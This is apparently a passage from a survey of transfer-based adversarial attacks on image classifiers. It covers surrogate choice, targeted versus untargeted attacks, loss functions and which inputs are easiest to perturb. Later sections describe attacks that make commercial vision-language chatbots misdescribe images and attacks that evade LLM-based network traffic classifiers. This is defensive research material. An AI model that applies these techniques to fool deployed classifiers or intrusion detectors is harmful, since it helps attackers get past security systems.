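Researchers have often assumed that transfer attacks pose the greatest threat when the surrogate has the victim's architecture and training procedure. Miller and Vosoughi tested this by saving a copy of each surrogate after every epoch (one pass through the training data). They counted the copy with the lowest validation loss, which came between epochs 80 and 89, as fully trained and compared it with earlier, undertrained copies.

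On CIFAR-10, stopping a surrogate's training early made it worse at classifying images but much better for attacking other models. A momentum attack computed on a fully trained ResNet18 reduced a separately trained ResNet18 to 15.6% accuracy, while the best undertrained version of the surrogate reduced it to 2.2%. When the victim was a GoogLeNet, its accuracy fell to 26.6% with the fully trained surrogate and 5.6% with the undertrained one.

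The ImageNet results show how the value of undertraining compares with that of knowing the architecture. The figures are the victim's accuracy after the attack, in per cent, so lower is better for the attacker.

| Victim | Same architecture, fully trained | Same architecture, undertrained | Best other architecture, undertrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| SENet18 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
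| MobileNetV2 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 11.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 18.1 | 10.1 | 18.2 |
| DenseNet121 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 12.6 |

When the surrogate and victim had the same architecture, undertraining the surrogate made the attack more successful against every victim except MobileNetV2. Miller and Vosoughi also argue that an undertrained surrogate of a different architecture can beat a fully trained one of the same architecture. On ImageNet, this happened in only one of 20 pairings, ResNet18 against SENet18, although two others came very close. Knowing the victim's architecture still helped the attacker, but copying its whole training procedure usually made the attack less successful.

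Their explanation fits the theory about flat loss surfaces. The undertrained surrogates had less sharply curved loss surfaces, and their gradients remained similar to those of other models. The effect disappeared when both models were adversarially trained and resisted iterative attacks, and it was weaker when the surrogate was trained with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight.

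Other departures from the victim's training procedure can help the attacker. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), perturbations from adversarially trained surrogates reduced the victims' accuracy more than those from ordinary surrogates. But *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compared 68 defended CIFAR-10 models and found no consistent relation between a surrogate's robustness and how well its perturbations transferred.

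Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, looked at the choice among many ready-made surrogates. They used 48 ImageNet models and 100 images that all of them classified correctly. Instead of fixing a budget, they measured how large a perturbation each attack needed to fool the victim. If $d_{\text{transfer}}$ is the average size for the transferred attack, $d_{\text{white}}$ for a white-box attack and $d_{\text{query}}$ for an attack that uses 2,000 queries and no surrogate, their score is

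$$T = \frac{d_{\text{query}} - d_{\text{transfer}}}{d_{\text{query}} - d_{\text{white}}}.$$

A score of 1 means transfer worked as well as using the victim's weights, and 0 means it worked no better than querying the victim. Surrogates from the victim's own family often scored well, near 0.7 among the MobileNetV2 models, but not always. An EfficientNet, for example, was a better surrogate for a large MixNet than a medium-sized MixNet was.

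Maho and colleagues then excluded models from the victim's family and compared ways of choosing a surrogate for DI-FGSM, the attack that randomly transforms the image. A random choice scored −0.16, so the attacker would have done better without a surrogate. Choosing the model whose outputs most resembled the victim's scored 0.18 and took 200 queries. Choosing the surrogate whose perturbations worked best on the attacker's other models scored 0.38 and needed no queries. Their method, FiT, which multiplies the two measures, scored 0.40. The best possible choice for each image scored 0.52.

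Once the attacker had tested perturbations on other models, information about the victim added only 0.02. Using several surrogates helped more. Three chosen at random scored 0.43 together, and three chosen by FiT scored 0.64. These scores slightly overstate transfer, because they assume that the attacker knows exactly how far to move along each perturbation. I-FGSM, a simpler attack, still scored only −0.03 with FiT, and the study did not test single-step FGSM.

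### Knowledge held and success lost

The studies use different attacks, tasks and measures, so a ten-point drop in one is not equivalent to a ten-point drop in another. The last column shows which rows can be compared. "Accuracy" means the victim's accuracy after the attack, so higher accuracy means a less successful attack.

| What the attacker loses | Study and measure | With it | Without it | Can be compared with |
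|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Wu and colleagues, targeted success | 89.2–93.9% | 79.5–85.6% | Same study |
| Architecture (FastFlow victim) | Wu and colleagues, targeted success | 81.8–85.6% | 83.2–86.8% | Same study |
| Data from the victim's environment | Wu and colleagues, targeted success | 81.5% | 42.1–48.5% | Same study |
| Architecture | Miller and Vosoughi, accuracy | 4.4–18.1% | 16.5–29.4% | No other row |
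| Weights and architecture | Wang and colleagues, success | 99.4–100% | 32.2–67.5% | No other row |
| Matching numerical precision | Huckelberry and colleagues, accuracy | 51.1% | 50.0% | No other row (50,000 queries) |
| The victim's own training data | *TransferBreaker*, attack score | 45.2–53.4 | 40.7–48.9 | No other row |
| Weights and some training data | Suciu and colleagues, targeted success | 80% | 18–19% | Same study |
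| Weights and exact architecture | Suciu and colleagues, targeted success | 80% | 10–20% | Same study |
| Weights and some features | Suciu and colleagues, targeted success | 80% | 3–7% | Same study |
| Control of some pixels | Suciu and colleagues, targeted success | 80% | 4–80% | Same study |
| Weights | *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, targeted success | 64.3% | 0% | No other row |
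| Weights (four surrogates) | *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, accuracy | 1.7% | 21.4% | Next row |
| Knowledge of the defence (one surrogate) | *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, accuracy | 30.3% | 38.1% | Previous row |
| A method for choosing the surrogate | Maho and colleagues, score *T* | 0.40 | −0.16 | No other row (200 queries) |

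## Why is a chosen wrong class harder to reach than any wrong class?

A classifier with a thousand classes can get an image wrong in 999 ways. An untargeted attack needs only one of those classes to overtake the true class on the victim, while a targeted attack needs the target class to overtake all 999 others. With $z_k$ as the victim's logit for class $k$, $y$ as the true class and $t$ as the target, the two conditions are

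$$\text{untargeted: } \max_{k\ne y} z_k > z_y, \qquad \text{targeted: } z_t > \max_{k\ne t} z_k .$$

Any targeted success also counts as an untargeted one, but most untargeted successes would fail as targeted attacks because the model predicts a wrong class other than the chosen one. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a faster, often less accurate way of running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input.

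A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, each with one label. An untargeted attack only has to push the image across the nearest boundary of its region. A targeted attack has to move the image into a particular region, which may be far away or lie behind other regions. In the three-class example, the untargeted step needed a budget of 0.075, and the targeted step toward C needed 0.2.

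That example had only one model. When the perturbation has to transfer from a surrogate to a victim, the target class may also occupy a different region in each. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) points out that a direction leading to the target class in one model may not lead there in another, because their boundaries differ in shape and extent.

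### The first large test

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) measured how well attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class and attacks aimed at any wrong class transfer between ImageNet networks. They chose 100 photographs that five networks (three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) all classified correctly. For each photograph, they hand-picked a target class very different in meaning from its content. They then computed perturbations on one or four of the networks and tested them on a network they had not used.

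| Steps | Surrogates | Victim gave any wrong class (%) | Victim gave the chosen class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One | 61–95 | 0–4 |
| 100 | Four | 94–100 | 11–46 |
| 1 (FGSM) | Four | 74–80 | 0–1 |

With one surrogate, the 100-step targeted attack always produced the chosen class on the surrogate but almost never on the victim. Larger perturbations didn't help, but using four surrogates did, so the improvement must come from the surrogates themselves. The attack worked best on ResNet victims, which gave the chosen class for 38% to 46% of the images, and in those tests two of the four surrogates were also ResNets. GoogLeNet, which had no closely related model among its surrogates, gave the chosen class for only 11%. All these perturbations were large by today's standards, with a root-mean-square change of 17 to 31 brightness steps out of 255.

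Liu and colleagues mapped each network's predictions on a plane through a photograph of an anemone fish. One axis followed VGG-16's gradient and the other a random direction. The boundaries of the "anemone fish" region nearly coincided in all five networks, which helps explain why untargeted attacks transfer. Farther out, the networks assigned different labels, and even the three ResNets differed from one another. Each network's map contained at most 21 of the 1,000 labels, so most target classes did not appear on the plane.

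They offer this as a partial explanation for why single-step targeted attacks fail, since those attacks search along only one line. The explanation can only be partial because the map covers one photograph and follows an untargeted gradient. But the single-step attacks failed even without transfer. A targeted step along the plain gradient, without the sign function, reached the chosen class at most 1% of the time on the same network that supplied the gradient.

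The average cosine between two networks' gradients was also low, between 0.01 and 0.04, which Liu and colleagues call almost orthogonal. This is still above chance, since two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003. This slight agreement may be enough for a large perturbation to push an image out of its true class, but too little to steer it into a chosen class.

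A second map used the direction of a targeted perturbation computed on four networks. The region classified as the target was much smaller in the fifth network than in those four, but had almost the same centre. A targeted attacker therefore has reason to keep moving the input towards that centre even after the surrogates assign it the target class.

Liu and colleagues also submitted their images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, without knowing its model, training data or full list of labels. Of the targeted images computed on four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the true content, but only 18% received labels that the researchers judged by eye to be close to the target. With VGG-16 as the only surrogate, the figures were 57% and 2%. In one successful case, a photograph of rose hips was altered to be classified as "stupa", a Buddhist monument, and Clarifai returned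 "Buddha", "gold" and "temple".

### Easy and hard targets

The success rate of a targeted attack depends heavily on who picks the class, and how. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three cases. In the average case, the target is a random wrong class. For the best case, they attack every wrong class and report the easiest one, and for the worst case they report the hardest. (On ImageNet they tried 100 random classes per image instead of all 999.)

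In these tests, the attacker had full access to the model's weights and could run FGSM with any budget. An attack counted as a failure only if no budget produced the target class. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Dataset | Attack | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 100 | 42 | 0 |
| MNIST | Iterative version | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 99 | 51 | 1 |
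| CIFAR-10 | Iterative version | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet | FGSM | 100 | 2 | 0 |
| ImageNet | Iterative version | 100 | 99 | 98 |

A single step is therefore a poor targeted attack, even for someone who has the weights. It reaches a random target class about half the time when there are ten classes, and hardly ever when there are a thousand. The iterative results show that the target regions are close enough to reach. On ImageNet, the iterative attack needed an average perturbation budget of 0.004 for the easiest class, 0.01 for a random one and 0.03 for the hardest.

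The target matters just as much when the attack has to transfer. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) ranked the classes by the probability the model assigned to each for the unmodified image, then used a cross-entropy attack to target classes progressively lower in the ranking. With the second-ranked class as the target, 89.9% of the attacks transferred. The rate fell to 76.7% for the tenth class, 49.7% for the 200th and 25.1% for the last of the thousand.

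Targeting the second-ranked class is close to making an untargeted attack, so a paper that does this can report a high "targeted" success rate. The SHIELD study targeted the least likely class instead, and when the attacker didn't have the model's weights, the attack reached that class on none of the photographs.

### Where untargeted errors land

An untargeted step favours the wrong classes to which the surrogate already assigns the highest probabilities, so a photograph of a dog tends to end up labelled as another breed. The high success rate for targeted attacks on the model's second-ranked class is consistent with this, since that class is the easiest to reach.

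Different models also often make the same mistake. When Liu and colleagues transferred untargeted adversarial images computed on VGG-16, pairs of networks that both misclassified an image agreed on the wrong label 13% to 40% of the time. If each network's label were drawn at random from the 999 wrong ones, they would agree about 0.1% of the time.

The wrong label that networks shared was sometimes far from the true class, though. The most common wrong label was "jigsaw puzzle" on four of the five networks and "prayer rug" on GoogLeNet. Both objects are heavily patterned, and the networks may have been responding to the perturbation, which is itself a visible pattern at this size. Errors probably stay closest to the true class when the perturbation budget is small.

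The harm an attack can do depends on which wrong class it reaches. If an attack makes a mushroom identification app mistake one edible species for another, nobody suffers, but if it makes the app label a death cap as edible, somebody may die. An untargeted success rate counts both errors equally. An attacker who wants the second kind of error can use any edible species as the wrong label, so the attack falls between targeted and untargeted. Its difficulty depends on which edible species is easiest to reach.

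Untargeted success rates can also make transfer look stronger than it is. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* therefore repeats its usual untargeted test at a budget of 16/255 with chosen target classes. It also runs a targeted test at 4/255, which it describes as an overly strict stress test.

### Why cross-entropy stalls

A targeted attacker needs many steps, and needs to continue after the surrogate gives the chosen answer. Cross-entropy is badly suited to this. If $p_t$ is the probability that the surrogate gives the target class, the loss changes with the target's logit at the rate

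$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_t} = -1 + p_t .$$

At the start, $p_t$ is close to 0 and the rate is close to −1. Once $p_t$ reaches 0.999, the rate is −0.001, and the attack has almost nothing left to gain by raising the target's score. Zhao and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the logit loss, which is minus the target's logit:

$$L_{\text{logit}} = -z_t, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{logit}}}{\partial z_t} = -1 .$$

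The rate stays at −1 however confident the surrogate becomes, so each further step still tries to raise the target's score. They compared the two losses on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs with a budget of 16/255. Both versions used momentum, random resizing and padding of the image, and smoothed gradients. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the targeted success rates on the victims, in per cent, were:

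| Victim | Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9 | 39.4 | 42.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | Logit | 29.3 | 63.3 | 72.5 |
| VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 17.3 | 27.3 | 30.4 |
| VGG-16 | Logit | 24.0 | 55.7 | 62.7 |
| Inception v3 | Cross-entropy | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Inception v3 | Logit | 3.0 | 7.2 | 9.4 |

Earlier studies had typically stopped at 20 steps or fewer, where the two losses give similar results and targeted transfer looks nearly impossible. The logit loss has no inherent advantage in a single step. In the three-class example, it would shrink the margin of A over C by $7\varepsilon$, compared with $8\varepsilon$ for cross-entropy, because it optimizes only for raising C, not for lowering A as well.

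Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the vanishing gradient, but that can't be the whole explanation. These attacks take the sign of the gradient, which discards its size, and the momentum formula also rescales each gradient before adding it to the total. Writing out the cross-entropy step shows what else changes:

$$-\nabla_x L_{\text{CE}} = (1-p_t)\Big(\nabla_x z_t - \sum_{k\ne t} \frac{p_k}{1-p_t}\,\nabla_x z_k\Big).$$

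The sign function removes the factor $1-p_t$, unless it has become too small for the computer to handle accurately. The remaining direction raises the target class's score and lowers its rivals' scores, with each rival weighted by its share of the probability not assigned to the target. Late in the attack, these shares are ratios of tiny numbers that may be peculiar to the surrogate. The logit loss ignores these shares, which is a plausible reason why it transfers better, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this separately.

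*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) tracked the scores of 50 adversarial images during the attack. With cross-entropy, the target's logit and its margin over other classes rose quickly in the first few steps. With the logit loss, they kept rising, although the scores of other classes also rose considerably. The paper therefore adjusts the loss to widen the margin, for instance by scaling the logits down so that $p_t$ approaches 1 more slowly. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) reports that normalising the logits improves further on the logit loss. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues found no such benefit from the 2023 adjustments, which averaged 14.5% across all its models, compared with 14.8% for the plain logit loss.

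The choice of loss matters much less when the attacker knows roughly what architecture the victim uses. When Zhao and colleagues combined several surrogates, some with an architecture similar to the victim's, targeted attacks succeeded on average 88.1% of the time with the logit loss and 87.7% with cross-entropy after 100 steps. The logit loss did much better than cross-entropy only when no surrogate resembled the victim.

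Zhao and colleagues also used the logit loss to compute one perturbation per target class, starting from a plain grey image, and added each one to 1,000 photographs. On VGG-16, whose weights they had, the perturbations produced the target class 65.9% of the time. When they removed the limit on perturbation size, the perturbations began to show recognisable features of the target class. The researchers conclude that targeted transfer depends on class features that many models learn and people also understand. An untargeted attack can succeed without such features, because it only has to disrupt whatever the victim model relies on.

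On Google's Cloud Vision service, the logit attack put the target among the returned labels for 18% of 100 images and removed the true label for 51%. With cross-entropy, the figures were 7% and 51%. The service returns up to ten labels. A targeted attack succeeded if the target appeared anywhere among them, while an untargeted attack succeeded only if the true class was missing from the whole list. Counting only the first label would probably have widened the gap between the two kinds of attack.

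### How far the methods have moved from FGSM

Wang and colleagues' benchmark lets readers compare single-step FGSM with recent targeted attacks. All the attacks used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, but the targeted attacks took 300 steps. Everywhere Attack splits the image into small regions and attacks all of them, so that the target's features appear in whichever regions a model relies on. L2T, originally an untargeted attack, transforms the image before computing each gradient. The figures are success rates in per cent.

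| Victim | FGSM, any wrong class | Logit loss, chosen class | Everywhere Attack, chosen class | L2T, chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 54.6 | 22.8 | 64.2 | 80.5 |
| MobileNetV2 | 48.2 | 16.7 | 72.7 | 88.6 |
| Inception v3 | 32.8 | 19.4 | 44.5 | 79.4 |
| ViT (transformer) | 11.9 | 2.4 | 23.0 | 41.5 |
| Swin (transformer) | 19.4 | 10.5 | 54.7 | 84.3 |

The best targeted attacks now reach a chosen class more often than FGSM causes any error. L2T did better than Everywhere Attack on all these victims in Wang and colleagues' results, although they name Everywhere Attack as the strongest in its category. They also conclude that attacks on a network's intermediate features consistently beat attacks on its logits, but one feature-based method, FFT, did worse than the logit loss on all seven undefended victims.

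The logit loss scored much lower here than in the original experiments, with 22.8% on VGG-16 instead of 62.7%. Part of the gap may come from the surrogate. Wang and colleagues recommend newer ResNet weights, which are more robust and come from training with more varied images.

Like FGSM, these attacks limit the change to each pixel and follow gradients computed on a surrogate, but they differ in most other ways. FGSM computes one gradient on the unmodified image, while these attacks compute hundreds on altered copies and may use another loss. The extra computation is not a serious obstacle, since Zhao and colleagues ran 300 steps in about three seconds per image on a single graphics processor.

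### When surrogate and victim share no classes

All these attacks use the surrogate's score for the target class, so they assume that the surrogate has that class among its labels. An attacker without the victim's training data may have no such surrogate. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, worked around this by matching each of the victim's classes to closely related classes in the surrogate and using those as proxies. They found that targeted attacks could transfer between models whose label lists did not overlap.

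Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, specified the target with a photograph instead of a class label. They trained a generator network that takes the source photograph and a photograph of the target class and produces the perturbation. During training, the generator learns to make the surrogate's intermediate features for the perturbed image resemble those for the target photograph. Because this training uses no class labels, the attacker can later supply a picture of something the surrogate has no class for.

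All training used ImageNet and a budget of 16/255, and the attacked classifiers identified bird species, aircraft and cars. Targeted success ranged from about 5% to 21%. On the 200 bird species, an attack that ignored the target picture would score about 0.5%, and two earlier methods scored roughly that. However, ImageNet also contains birds, cars and aircraft, so the surrogate had learned related features.

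The results were weaker on small images of broad categories. CIFAR-10, STL-10 and a set of house-number photographs each have ten classes, so an attack that ignored the target would reach it about 10% of the time. Success was 9% to 13% on CIFAR-10, 6% to 7% on STL-10, and 16% to 19% on the house numbers.

Gonçalves and colleagues argue that earlier work on this problem overstated what an attacker without the data could do. The earlier attacks trained their generators on other images but computed the loss with a surrogate trained on the victim's dataset, so in gray-box terms the attacker knew the training data.

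### Vision-language models

Commercial chatbots that accept images answer in free text instead of choosing from a list of classes, so a targeted attacker aims for a specific wrong description, such as one of elephants when the photograph shows a pizza. The attacker usually picks a target image and tries to make the model describe the source photograph as if it were that image.

Such a model first passes the picture through a vision encoder, a network that turns it into numerical features for the language model to read. The encoders in commercial products are secret, but attackers can download others, such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, look for the perturbation that brings the two images' features closest together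 on several encoders at once:

$$\min_{\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{m} D_m\big(f_m(x+\delta),\, f_m(x_{\text{target}})\big).$$

Here $f_m$ is the $m$-th encoder and $D_m$ measures how far apart the features are. One part of $D_m$ compares a single summary of each whole image. The other part groups features from small patches of each image and matches the groups between images, giving less weight to groups that have no good counterpart. The attack also varies the image's brightness and colour balance at each step, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one encoder's response to exact pixel values. It keeps FGSM's limit on how much each pixel can change, but it uses no class label and takes more than one step.

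Getting a commercial model to give a chosen wrong description of an image remains harder than getting it to give any wrong description. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5, its method produced a wrong description for 67% of images and the intended one for 26%. M-Attack, a method from 2025, achieved 52% and 7%. On another of the three commercial models in the study, the newer method raised targeted success from 47% to 79%, so the results depended heavily on which model was attacked.

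Jia and colleagues report that their attack consistently outperforms earlier transfer attacks on both open-source and closed-source models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows individual cases in which attacks also affected more recent commercial models, using the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three described an image of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. When a photograph of a bird was perturbed to make the models describe a pair of scissors, their descriptions shifted only towards metallic or scissor-like features. A targeted success rate for free text therefore depends heavily on how closely researchers require a description to match the target.

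## Which inputs are easiest to perturb successfully?

Some inputs are much easier to perturb than others, regardless of which surrogate the attacker uses or which wrong class they want. This helps the attacker more if they can choose their inputs. In the earlier examples, the advertiser can send whichever draft emails get past the filter, but the man at the door camera must use his own face.

An average success rate is of little use to the man, because an attack that works on 20% of faces may have almost no chance with his. If it fails, he can train another surrogate, accept a larger perturbation or settle for a different wrong identity, but he can't switch to an easier face. The advertiser can try many emails. If each had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one in a batch of ten would succeed 89% of the time. In practice the chances aren't independent, because the advertiser computes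 all ten perturbations with the same surrogate, and any mismatch between it and the victim model may affect them all. Some emails are also easier to perturb successfully than others, so an advertiser who can recognise them needs to send fewer.

### Detection tasks narrow the choice

In a detection task, the attacker usually wants to perturb only the items the detector looks for, such as malware. A success rate averaged over all items therefore includes errors that don't help the attacker.

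Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, reports the rate both ways. The victims were seven large language models that read a text description of a network connection, including the number of packets and bytes sent, and labelled it as normal or as one of several kinds of attack. Li used an iterative attack instead of FGSM. The perturbations were computed on a surrogate made of decision trees and trained on public benchmark data, without querying the victims.

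| Dataset | Features | Features the attacker can set directly | Success on all traffic (%) | Success on attack traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 41 | 20 | 29 | 39 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 41 | 15 | 29 | 41 |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 25 | 14 | 69 | 78 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 82 | 25 | 31 | 57 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 83 | 27 | 54 | 64 |

On all five datasets, the attack succeeded more often on the traffic that an attacker would want to disguise. These higher rates probably overstate the danger, because any wrong label counts as a success. The model still labels a connection as an attack if it mistakes an attempt to overload a server for an attempt to scan it. Li also counted an answer as an error if it matched none of the labels. An attacker who needs the label "normal" is making a targeted attack, and the table doesn't give the success rate for that.

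The third column shows how few features the attacker can use. An attacker who controls one end of a connection can choose how many packets to send, but not what the other machine replies or how long the reply takes to arrive. Other features, such as the rate of connections to a service, depend on many connections, so the attacker can influence them only indirectly. Li let the attack change only the features that the sender sets directly. In the FAIL model's terms, this restriction limits the attacker's leverage.

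The limit makes the attack more realistic but doesn't guarantee that anyone could send the altered traffic. The attack could still produce a fractional number of packets, or a byte total that contradicts the average packet size. Li also did not check whether the altered connections would still do any harm. On NSL-KDD, rounding the whole-number features after the attack lowered its success rate by 22% to 26% at budgets of 0.15 or more.

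### A selection rule for FGSM

The linear approximation behind FGSM also provides a way to rank inputs. Let $m$ be the surrogate's margin between the predicted class and a rival, and let $h_i$ be the rate at which this margin rises as feature $i$ increases. A step of $\varepsilon$ against the sign of each $h_i$ lowers the margin to about

$$m - \varepsilon\sum_i |h_i| .$$

The prediction flips when this falls below zero, which happens when

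$$m < \varepsilon\sum_i |h_i| , \qquad\text{or}\qquad \varepsilon > \frac{m}{\sum_i |h_i|} .$$

An input is therefore easy to perturb if its margin is small compared with the sum of the absolute gradients, which we call the gradient sum. Strictly, FGSM takes its signs from the gradient of the loss, not the margin. With two classes, both gradients give the same step, because the loss for the predicted class rises exactly when the margin falls. With more classes, the steps can differ on some features, but they will be similar if one other class has most of the remaining probability.

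Suppose an attacker has three inputs to choose from:

| Input | Margin | Gradient sum | Flips once ε exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 12 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 |

Input 1 has the same numbers as the source input in the earlier three-class example. Sorting the three inputs by margin alone, smallest first, would list them from hardest to easiest to perturb. Input 3 has the smallest margin but needs the largest budget, because changing its features barely affects the margin. Input 2 flips at the smallest budget despite having the largest margin.

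How much the choice of input matters depends on the budget. At 0.06, only input 2 flips, so an attacker who picks either of the others fails. At 0.12, all three flip, so the attacker succeeds with any of them.

If the attacker can change only some of the features, as in the traffic study, the gradient sum should include only those features. If features outside the attacker's control accounted for 9 of the 12 in input 2's gradient sum, the remaining 3 would give a threshold of 0.60/3, or 0.20, and input 2 would go from the easiest of the three to the hardest. Clipping has a similar but usually smaller effect on images, because a pixel that can't move further contributes nothing.

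Computing the margin and its gradient takes about as much computation as FGSM, so an attacker can rank thousands of inputs before submitting any. The ranking is less reliable at larger budgets, where the linear approximation is less accurate. It is also based on the surrogate, so it may not hold for a victim the attacker has never queried. In the earlier example of transfer, the same source input flipped at 0.075 on the surrogate but needed 0.145 on the victim.

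### Images that plain noise can flip

In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) ran the largest test of how much the choice of image matters. They kept only the 19,025 ImageNet validation images, about 38% of the set, that seven models all classified correctly. Five of the models were convolutional networks, from the early AlexNet to DenseNet-121, and two were vision transformers. This filter, like others of its kind, probably removed many of the images that are easiest to attack.

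Before using any gradients, Ozbulak and colleagues tried to change the models' predictions with three crude alterations. They added random steps up or down to every pixel value, added Gaussian noise, and shifted all pixel values by the same amount (which they call a change in contrast, although it changes the brightness). No pixel value could change by more than 38/255. At least one of these alterations changed at least one model's prediction for 9,615 images, about half of the total. They call these images fragile.

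The definition of a fragile image is broad, since it required only one error across seven models and several attempts with each kind of noise. The perturbation budget was also more than twice the 16/255 common in recent comparisons. Even so, the result shows that noise alone can cause some of the errors attributed to a gradient attack.

Ozbulak and colleagues then attacked every image with PGD, the momentum attack MI-FGSM, and an attack by Carlini and Wagner that tries to keep the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images small. All three are iterative, and the study did not test single-step FGSM. Each attack tried to make the surrogate predict a randomly chosen class, but any wrong prediction by the victim counted as a transfer. The seven models formed 42 ordered pairs of surrogate and victim, so an image could transfer up to 42 times. Averaged over the three attacks,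 1,743 images transferred more than 25 times and 585 transferred fewer than five times.

To find easy images without attacking all of them, they tried several measures based on the model's output for the unmodified image. One was the ratio of the second-highest probability to the highest:

$$Q = \frac{p_{\text{second}}}{p_{\text{first}}} = e^{-(z_{\text{first}} - z_{\text{second}})} .$$

The second equality follows from the definition of softmax, so this ratio is another way of writing the margin between the top two logits. The earlier cat photograph has a margin of 1, so its ratio is $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. A ratio close to one means the model nearly predicted the second-ranked class.

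The ratio correlated moderately with how often an image transferred (0.58 for PGD, 0.57 for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.42 for MI-FGSM). Images with higher ratios also needed smaller perturbations. An even simpler measure, one minus the highest probability, predicted the number of transfers about equally well.

A correlation of 0.58 leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained. Based on the selection rule, one reason may be that the ratio includes the margin but not the gradient sum. Ozbulak and colleagues did not measure gradients for this purpose, so their results can't show how much the gradient sum would add. The paper doesn't specify whether the probabilities come from the surrogate, the victim or several models together. A gray-box attacker who can't query the victim has only the surrogate's probabilities.

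The differences between images were still very large. The next table compares the average transfer rates, in per cent, of the tenth of the images with the lowest ratios (hardest) and the tenth with the highest (easiest). For each victim, it uses the surrogate whose attacks transferred to it best.

| Victim | Surrogate | PGD, hardest | PGD, all | PGD, easiest | MI-FGSM, hardest | MI-FGSM, all | MI-FGSM, easiest |
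|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ViT-L | 1.7 | 34.2 | 88.2 | 80.6 | 94.2 | 98.9 |
| SqueezeNet | AlexNet | 5.6 | 47.8 | 94.0 | 90.3 | 96.2 | 99.5 |
| VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | 5.4 | 33.6 | 75.4 | 80.0 | 90.5 | 95.6 |
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 7.4 | 29.4 | 69.2 | 53.2 | 68.2 | 81.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 5.4 | 27.7 | 73.2 | 51.7 | 68.6 | 83.5 |
| ViT-B | ViT-L | 52.6 | 67.2 | 86.0 | 78.4 | 84.6 | 91.2 |
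| ViT-L | ViT-B | 27.5 | 44.7 | 72.8 | 50.3 | 63.6 | 75.7 |

Against ResNet-50, PGD succeeded about nine times as often on the easiest images as on the hardest, while MI-FGSM succeeded only about one and a half times as often. This fits the selection rule, because MI-FGSM's successful perturbations were roughly three times as large as PGD's in straight-line distance, and a large enough perturbation overcomes even a wide margin. An attacker with a weak attack or a small budget therefore gains the most from choosing inputs carefully. The gaps for PGD were also smaller when the surrogate and the victim were both transformers, so the choice of image seems to matter less when the two models are similar.

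All these rates are higher than an attacker who submits one finished image should expect. The researchers tested the image on the other models after every step of the attack, for up to 50 steps and up to five randomly chosen target classes, and counted a success if any version of the image fooled the victim model.

### Ordering inputs under a query limit

*Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who has a large pool of inputs and wants a fixed number of successes with as few queries as possible, because each query may cost money or alert the defender. The attacker has models trained for the same task as the victim model and can see the victim model's scores for every class.

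The attacker first uses the local models to perturb every input and submits each result once. For the inputs that fail, the attacker then uses further queries to improve the perturbation, starting from the failed version instead of the original.

The first phase orders inputs by how easily they were perturbed to fool the local models, starting with those that fooled the most models and breaking ties by the fewest PGD steps. If every step has the same size, the number of steps roughly measures the budget at which the prediction flips. The selection rule estimates that budget from a single gradient.

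The victim was a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist attacks, and the pool held 1,000 images. The table gives the average number of queries needed to reach a given number of untargeted successes by transfer alone.

| Local models | Order | First success | 10 successes | 20 successes | 50 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary networks | Random | 11.4 | 100.8 | 199.6 | 496.6 |
| Three ordinary networks | Easiest first | 1.4 | 20.4 | 54.2 | 218.2 |
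| Two adversarially trained networks | Random | 4.0 | 26.0 | 50.4 | 124.2 |
| Two adversarially trained networks | Easiest first | 1.0 | 11.8 | 25.6 | 63.8 |

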